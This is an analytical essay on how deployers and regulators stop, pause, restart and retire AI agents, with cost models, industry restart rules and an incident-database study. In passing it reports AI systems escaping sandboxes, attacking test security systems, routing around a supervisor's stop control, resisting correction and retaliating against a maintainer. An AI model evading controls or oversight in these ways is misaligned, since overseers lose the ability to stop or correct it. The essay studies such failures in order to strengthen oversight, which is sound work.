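When a whole industry depends on an activity, the harm from stopping it can continue after the stop ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, new permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill may have caused some of this, but a company that moves its rigs elsewhere may not bring them back when a moratorium ends.

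OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra for several weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one of the pre-release tests, in which researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but a model might also behave well because it recognised the test.

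Outsiders could object at this stage too. According to Perez, Executive Order 14409 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme that could give the government up to 30 days of access to an advanced model before other trusted partners receive it. Officials could use that time to find faults, but the scheme wouldn't let them block the release.

### From limited rollout to full operation

A limited rollout keeps mistakes small while the deployer learns how the system behaves. If the retailer sends the agent only 5% of refunds, any fault will cost about a twentieth of what it would in full operation. Escalation is the main instrument at this stage because reviewers have time to check a large share of the agent's decisions. They should also record how often alarms are false and how quickly someone answers, since the retailer will need both figures to choose its defaults for full operation.

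OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access for defensive work. Its monitors can pause a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. If another company's software started the task through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

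In full operation, routine decisions should need fewer approvals, but the stop mechanism needs regular testing because it can become ineffective as the system changes. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a delivery company run by a group of agents. At first, a supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes. The agents then learn to save old routes and repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, deliveries to the region continue, even though every agent stays within its permissions.

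Han and Boyle suggest moving the control to the point where vehicles leave, so that each dispatch needs current authorisation for its region. The company should test the new control before the old one loses its effect. They also suggest keeping a list of what each control assumes and which changes require a new test. They offer this as a research agenda and haven't tested it on real systems, but the precaution takes little effort. Before each update, the retailer could check whether the updated agent could pay customers some other way, such as with store credit, after the refund tool is cut off.

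### A worked case: an agent that issues wrong refunds

Amazon Web Services already sells customer-service software with agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The case below is invented.

The retailer's agent issues 20 refunds a minute at $60 each. A fault makes half of them wrong, so the retailer loses $600 a minute. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, and the reviewer answers 40 minutes later. Stopping the agent by hand takes one minute. The loss is $600 for each minute until the agent stops, as in the earlier formula for the cost of delay.

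| What happens | Instrument | Minutes until the agent halts | Loss | Valid refunds waiting when the reviewer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs until the reviewer answers | Escalation without suspensive effect | 46 | $27,600 | 0 |
| The alarm pauses the agent at once | Escalation with suspensive effect | 5 | $3,000 | 400 |
| A clerk notices at minute 12 and may stop the agent | Stop authority | 13 | $7,800 | 320 |

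The automatic pause saves $24,600 without any change to the alarm or the slow reviewer. The clerk notices the fault after the alarm detects it but still saves $19,800 by not having to wait for permission.

Now suppose the alarm was false. All 20 refunds a minute are valid, so a 40-minute pause delays 800 of them and prevents no loss. Whether the alarm should pause the agent therefore depends on how often it is right, what a delayed refund costs, and how much of the money the retailer can get back. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *u* the share of wrongly paid money that the retailer can't recover, and *w* the cost of delaying one valid refund. An automatic pause is better than waiting for the reviewer when

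*p* × *u* × $24,600 > *w* × (400*p* + 800(1 − *p*))

The left side is the expected loss that the pause prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from the delays. The table shows the lowest probability of the alarm being real that would justify a pause.

| Cost of delaying one refund | Retailer can recover nothing | Retailer can recover 95% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | Above 3.2% | Above 49% |
| $10 | Above 28% | Never |

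If a delay costs $1 and the money is gone for good, the alarm should pause the agent even if 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If the retailer can recover nearly everything, the alarm should pause the agent only if at least about half of alarms are correct. If a delay costs $10, recovering the money later is always cheaper than making customers wait.

The number of false alarms in a year also matters. Suppose the retailer has one real fault a year, can't recover the money and loses $1 for each delayed refund. With ten false alarms a year, pausing costs about $8,400 and saves $24,600. With one false alarm a day, pausing costs about $292,000 and saves the same amount. In that case, the retailer should improve the alarm and, in the meantime, let the agent run while someone on duty checks each alert. If that person answered within five minutes, the real fault would cost $6,600, and false alarms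 wouldn't delay any refunds.

A better design would make the errors reversible by holding every refund for an hour before sending the money. When the reviewer's stop took effect at minute 46, the agent would have approved 920 refunds, 460 of them wrong, but the retailer would not have sent any money. Customers would wait an extra hour, which few would notice if card refunds already take days. Clerks would still have to check all 920 refunds, which would take 46 hours of work at three minutes each. This design doesn't suit an agent whose actions are urgent, such as one that dispatches ambulances.

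Incident response begins once the agent halts. If the automatic pause stopped the agent, responders would have to trace the 50 wrong refunds already paid, find the fault and save the queue of waiting requests. Whoever approves the restart will need all of this.

### Restart rules in other industries

Laws on AI don't set restart conditions, but several older industries have explicit ones.

| Industry | What the operator must show | Who approves the restart |
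|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactors, after exceeding a safety limit | A review that records the cause and the basis for the corrective action | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| US drug trials, after a clinical hold | A complete written response to every deficiency | Usually a division director at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Boeing 737 MAX, after the 2019 grounding | Completion of the required corrective actions on each aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

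The US federal rule for nuclear reactors, published in the eCFR, is the simplest. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and get the Commission's authorisation before resuming operation.

The FDA's procedure also sets deadlines for the regulator. A clinical hold is an order to delay or suspend a drug trial. The agency can impose one by telephone, but it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. Once it receives the company's complete response, it has 30 days to decide whether the problems are solved. The company can dispute the hold but may not restart the trial until the FDA notifies it that the hold has ended.

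Restarting a system can require much more evidence than stopping it, as the 737 MAX shows. The FAA grounded the aircraft within days of the second of two crashes, before anyone had established the cause, and set no date for its return. The aircraft came back in November 2020, 20 months later, after a software change, new pilot training and recertification. The FAA needed proof that the danger was gone. Perez points out that the return didn't depend on the end of the accident investigation. Requiring proof of safety is better than requiring a finished report, because an investigation can establish a cause without anyone having fixed it.

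Han and Boyle propose the same principle for groups of AI agents. Someone with limited authority should be able to restrict a system at once on thin evidence, while restoring it should require new evidence and independent approval. An approver who has little to gain from a restart may delay it indefinitely. A deadline like the FDA's would force a decision, though it could still be a refusal. Perez would also require any emergency order against an AI system to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify them.

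### Bringing an AI system back

OpenAI resumed work in stages after the Hugging Face incident. The company had paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure environments.

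OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. This restart was much more careful than the one in early July, when OpenAI had fixed the server but not the agents' behaviour. However, OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them, and it doesn't mention any outside approval of the restart in its accounts.

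The retailer could bring its refund agent back in a similar way. Engineers would reproduce the fault, repair it and rerun the same cases. A finance manager who doesn't run the agent would then review the results and approve a partial return to service.

The agent might restart with 5% of refunds, which is one a minute. Three clerks could check each refund before the money is sent. Five hours without an error would mean 300 correct refunds in a row, which would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 1%. The retailer could then raise the agent's share in steps.

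The retailer should handle the queue as carefully as the agent, because the pause may have interrupted a refund after the agent sent the request but before it received confirmation. Nobody then knows whether the customer has the money. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, calls this problem *execution assurance*. When an outcome is unknown, its software may only look for more evidence or stay stopped, and may not simply repeat the action. The retailer should therefore check the bank's records before sending the refund again.

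Refunds that the agent never sent need a fresh check too, since a clerk may have paid some of these customers during the pause. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for networks of agents, has a suitable rule. Resuming a suspended participant doesn't automatically resubmit requests the network rejected during the suspension, and whoever made them has to confirm them again. Han and Boyle would likewise reject approvals from before the stop, because the facts behind them may have changed.

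Some halts can end without a person's involvement. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) treats a halt as a suspension that lasts until software can re-establish that the agent has authority to act. The software gathers the missing information or narrows what the agent may do. If that fails, the agent stays halted or the case goes to someone else. This approach suits an agent that paused because it lost contact with the sales database. If the agent was faulty, a person should approve the restart, because the software would be checking the agent's permissions, which were not the problem.

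For some time after a restart, the retailer should also respond to weaker alarms. The repair may have missed part of the fault, so an alarm is more likely to be real than before. That can justify an automatic pause even if the retailer would normally wait for a reviewer. Someone should test the stop again, because the repair may have changed how it works. Han and Boyle count a restart as successful only if the next intervention would still work.

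### What users receive meanwhile

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations and that organisations need to plan for it. The retailer's plan has to cover 1,200 refunds an hour. If it has kept six clerks who can process refunds, they can handle 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 1,080 an hour.

A simple program could handle much of the rest. Suppose it pays refunds only when a shop has scanned the returned item and the receipt matches, and that this covers 80% of requests. The remaining 240 an hour would need 12 clerks. The fallback shouldn't use the same model as the agent, because it might then have the same fault. The clerks also need regular practice, because people who haven't handled a refund for a year will be slow when they take over.

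Users can sometimes keep a restricted version of the service. When US regulators recalled about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature in 2023, Tesla sent a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. Similarly, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier. A restriction is enough only if it covers the dangerous behaviour.

People who already depend on a system may need different treatment from new users. Under a clinical hold on an ongoing trial, no new patients may start taking the drug. Patients already in the trial normally stop taking it too, but the FDA can let them continue if stopping would endanger them. A hospital that suspends an AI tool for adjusting insulin doses could likewise stop using it for new patients at once but keep it running under close supervision for current patients until staff can take over.

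The retailer should also tell customers that their refund is waiting, when to expect it and how to reach a person if they need the money urgently. Otherwise many will submit a second request, which adds more duplicates to the backlog.

### Retirement

Retirement is a stop with no planned restart. The deployer usually decides when to retire its agent, but the developer can force the decision by withdrawing the model. Unlike an emergency stop, retirement leaves time to hear objections first. A customer-service manager might point out that the agent handles refunds in a language none of the clerks speak.

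China's 2026 rules on chatbots that imitate people are unusual in requiring providers to plan for the end of a service. Perez notes that providers must set security requirements for termination in advance and notify users before a service ends. The retailer could do the same, and could run the replacement alongside the old agent until staff have shown that the replacement works and that they can stop it.

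Removing the old agent's access from every connected system may take time. In *OpenAgenet*, revoking a participant's authority ends its right to take new actions, but the services that list participants update their own records gradually. The retailer may therefore have to repeat its check that other systems refuse the agent's credentials. It should also keep the logs and a record of who retired the agent, when and why, because customers may dispute refunds months later.

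A pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding to retire the system. If all trials under a drug application stay on hold for a year or longer, the FDA may consider moving the application to inactive status. A deployer could set a shorter limit, such as 90 days, after which someone must either approve a restart plan or retire the system.

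## What falls between the instruments: evidence from recorded incidents

A deployer can assign an instrument to every stage and still have nobody stop the system when it causes harm. To see how often this happens, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses.

### What the study found

The database listed 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Where the models disagreed, he applied rules he had fixed in advance or decided the case himself. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 because AI played only an incidental part in them, which left 1,213.

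Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 incidents (80%), not counting an apology, a lawsuit or a later patch as a stop. In the other 241, companies halted their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

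The models also judged whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nobody did. In 340 of them, a stop was available but unused. The other 632 had no way to stop the system, though one would have been possible. Of these, 506 lacked someone with the authority to order or carry out a stop, and 126 lacked the technology. One of the 126 was a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras hadn't distinguished from the bright sky.

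The pattern changes with the system's autonomy. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. His published rates and counts imply this breakdown:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
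| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In 82 incidents involving an agentic system, nobody stopped it. In 47 of them, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 35, nobody could have, and Perez emphasises that the technology for a stop was usually missing (30 of the 35). The reasons people fail to act therefore matter at least as much as missing equipment.

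### Which conclusions survive

The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. If an alarm halts an agent before it hurts anyone, the event seldom makes the news, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often stops fail in general.

The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, which came after a car had killed a pedestrian.

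The two models often disagreed. Perez measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.47 on whether AI was central to the harm, 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible. They gave the same answer on what stopped the system 80% of the time, but "nothing" was such a common answer that they would have matched about 63% of the time by chance. They agreed on feasibility 60% of the time, compared with about 41% expected by chance.

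The count of 972 is therefore much more reliable than the division into 340 and 632, on which the two models' classifications differed in 273 incidents. Matching classifications can also be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' classifications matched, and changed five. Still, of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 82.6% had no stop, so the main finding holds for this set of reports.

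The claim that authority is usually what's missing is weaker. Perez instructed the models to count harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. To test this rule, he reclassified as technical gaps all 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. The share of legal gaps fell from 80% to 68%.

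That test is too weak, because the models had also applied the rule themselves. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps, only 257 of the 632 (41%) would be legal. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on how he classifies these harms. His choice is reasonable if a stop means taking down a known deepfake, which is technically easy, but much less reasonable if it means blocking every deepfake before anyone sees it.

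Perez also found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. This finding is not very informative, because he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent the technology for it.

Two conclusions are fairly well supported: most of the reported harms ran their course without anything stopping the system, and when something did stop a system, it was usually an institution. The finding about agentic systems points clearly towards missing technology, but it rests on 35 incidents and a comparison that Perez hadn't registered in advance. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 23 involved vehicles or robots, so the finding is weak evidence about the agents that now file expenses and write code.

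### The person who sees the danger can't stop the system

*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) opens with a software engineer who rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to his project. This is apparently the incident in Gomez and colleagues' test in which the agent then publicly targeted the maintainer. A maintainer can refuse an agent's code but cannot access the program that runs the agent, which belongs to someone else.

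Organisations have the same problem. Perez points out that banks and hospitals often encounter a fault before the model's developer does. They can suspend their own use, but they have no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

One remedy is to require action when the affected person requests it. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, someone who appears in an intimate image published without consent can ask a platform to remove it, without going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This gives platforms little time to check requests, so they may remove lawful images. The act also does not stop the program that made the image.

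Perez proposes something similar for deployers. If a hospital sent the authority credible evidence that a system had met a condition for stopping it, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a set date. If an authority received 2,000 such reports a year and each took two working days, it would need about 18 staff. Grouping reports about the same system would reduce the work and make a shared fault easier to see.

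### The person with authority lacks the means

In 2022, a police officer in San Francisco pulled over a driverless taxi operated by the company Cruise, and the car drove off. The officer had legal authority over the car but no way to control it. Perez counts this as one of only two incidents in the study in which a system resisted a stop. However, the taxi may have been following its ordinary driving program, so the case is better evidence of a missing control than of resistance. The other incident involved the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting claims about South African politics into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

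Regulators may have to trust a company's own account of whether it has deleted a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' data without proper consent. Outsiders can't easily confirm that every copy is gone, so the order relied on the company's sworn statement.

For machines, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password. Some people would stop machines maliciously or by mistake, as happens with escalators and train alarms. For software, authorities would need a control that works remotely, which is riskier. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory kill switch would itself create the danger. This objection is serious for a single switch that could shut down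 many companies' systems, because anyone who stole access to it could shut them down too, but it is much weaker for a button on one oven, which an attacker would have to reach in person.

### A warning gets an answer but nobody owns the next step

American courts used the program COMPAS for years to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, and its scores influenced bail and sentencing. Journalists reported in 2016 that the scores were racially skewed. That year the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge and allowed judges to keep using the scores, with cautions. Perez notes, however, that no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw the program.

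Something similar happened with OpenAI's alert of June 27. Staff investigated it and let the test continue, and OpenAI hasn't said who, if anyone, then had to find out how far into its network the agents had got. The same problem can arise under state reporting laws. California and New York tell developers where to send reports of critical safety incidents, but Perez finds that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with them.

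A deployer could require anyone who closes a serious warning without stopping the system to give a named person a question to answer by a set deadline. On June 27, the question might have been whether the agents had administrator access anywhere. If the deadline passed without an answer, the test would pause.

This rule takes staff time and causes some unnecessary pauses. A company with 20 serious warnings a week, each taking three hours to follow up, needs one and a half full-time staff for the work. For a hospital system that patients depend on, a missed deadline should trigger a page to a senior doctor instead of a pause.

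### One firm stops and another keeps running

An agent's sub-agents may run on another company's servers. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises risk standards from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as if it ended a single program. It argues that "killing the parent does not recall the children" if an agent has already delegated tasks and distributed passwords.

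The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, shows how hard it is to coordinate a response across companies. Antivirus firms, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but their cooperation was voluntary. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez wants a plan in place before deployment that binds every company needed to stop the system. The EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign written agreements with its suppliers about information and technical access. Those agreements could also specify who must stop what, in which order, and how each company confirms that it has done so.

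Most of the effort goes into negotiating and rehearsing the plan. Rehearsal matters because small failure rates compound. If a stop needs five companies and each has a 95% chance of doing its part on time, the chance that all five succeed is only 77% (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A deployer can improve the odds by using fewer suppliers or routing every action through one gate like Khan's.

### A stop doesn't undo what the agent has done

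Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent with an operator's credentials in a live Amazon Web Services environment, and an outage that lasted 13 hours. Docker has an interest in such stories because it sells tools for isolating software, but it is true that stopping an agent doesn't restore a service it has deleted. Messages and payments are often harder to reverse than deletions, because the recipient may already have read the message or spent the money.

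Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become final. The retailer, for example, could hold its refunds for an hour. A bank would hold a transfer before settlement, software would keep deleted files recoverable, and messages would be held until released. He would also require institutions to keep offline copies of essential records and test that they can restore them. Individuals could keep copies of their medical and financial records in a "vault" that no agent can reach.

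Delays inconvenience everyone who uses the service, and keeping files recoverable takes up storage. The vault would also collect sensitive records in one place, which would attract thieves. Perez would delay only actions whose possible harm justifies the wait, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

### Would Perez's reforms work?

Perez's broader programme would require companies to maintain the ability to stop AI systems at several sites, give officials emergency powers over infrastructure, widen access to evidence about risky systems, and prepare for failed stops.

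The duty to maintain stop capability should apply to whoever controls each site. Feldgoise and colleagues note that this may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology, so a law aimed only at developers would miss some necessary controls. Some controls are already for sale, including a product described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that blocks the credentials an agent needs. Chips that require a valid licence to run are much further from being ready. The Center for a New American Security, which proposed them in 2024, thinks existing versions need better protection against tampering and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate. A law could reasonably start with credentials and tool access.

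Perez's emergency power would let an agency order cloud providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specific activity, if the agency showed that this was necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons and expire unless the agency renewed it. Together with the restart conditions Perez also wants, these limits address many of the complaints about the June order against Anthropic. But cloud providers may not know which of a customer's programs is causing harm, so they might have to disconnect the customer entirely.

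The power to order a shutdown also depends on knowing whom to order. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues for public action partly because OpenAI's models had "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". But nobody had linked the attack to OpenAI during that time, so officials wouldn't have known where to send an order. An order from one country also couldn't easily reach an agent running in another. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

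Better access to evidence should therefore come first. Perez wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and their safety arguments, dispute the findings, and get an answer from the supervising authority. The EU's scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model but can't force a company to give it access. Connecticut will test a voluntary scheme from 2027 to 2030 with up to five approved verification organisations, which will have no power over companies that decline to join.

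A legal right of access would expose trade secrets and dangerous technical details to more people, and someone would have to supervise the evaluators. Perez does not solve that last problem. A public register of incidents would be cheaper and would also improve studies like his. California exempts its incident reports from public-records law and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, so researchers still depend heavily on press reports.

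Preparing for a failed stop is useful whatever caused the failure. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. He cites a bacterial bloom that shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026. No AI was involved, but a country that lost its desalination plants to a faulty AI agent would need the same reserve of drinking water. This preparation requires equipment and trained staff that sit idle most of the time. Countries would also have to prepare together, and *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents.

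### Containment or a kill switch?

Critics of this approach think it starts too late. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, argues that containment is still viable but the kill switch is not. Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can reach, for example with an isolated computer, narrow permissions, passwords that soon expire and a network that blocks unapproved connections.

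The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for this view. Before anyone can stop a system, somebody has to notice the harm and identify the system, which took OpenAI more than a week. A network that blocked the agents' route to the internet would have protected Hugging Face even if nobody had noticed the harm. But OpenAI had a sandbox, and the agents broke out of it twice.

Containment also does little about harm that a system causes while doing what its owner permits. Judges were supposed to see COMPAS scores, and a refund agent is supposed to pay refunds. Narrower permissions can limit the loss, but someone still has to notice the errors and stop the system.

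Stanford Law School's article favours controls that act before each step. It argues that a checkpoint triggered by, for example, the number of actions an agent has taken comes too late, because the agent may already have made the important decisions. It recommends human approval before risky actions, caps on spending and frequency, and a way to isolate an agent and reverse its changes, but it reports no tests of these controls. Human approval is probably the weakest of them, given how many dangerous commands testers approved in Anthropic's experiment, whereas a spending cap still works when the reviewer is tired.

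For an agent that can run code and reach a network, investment in containment should come first, because the agent can do so much damage before anyone reacts. But operators still need a way to stop the agent. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of escaping its limits, and an escape causes $600 of harm a minute for 46 minutes. The expected loss is $2,760 a year. Better containment that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the loss to $276, while an automatic pause after five minutes reduces it to $300. Using both reduces it to $30.

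That last figure holds only if the two controls fail independently. If any agent able to escape could also disable the pause, adding the pause to better containment would leave the expected loss at $276. This is another reason to run the pause where the agent can't change it.
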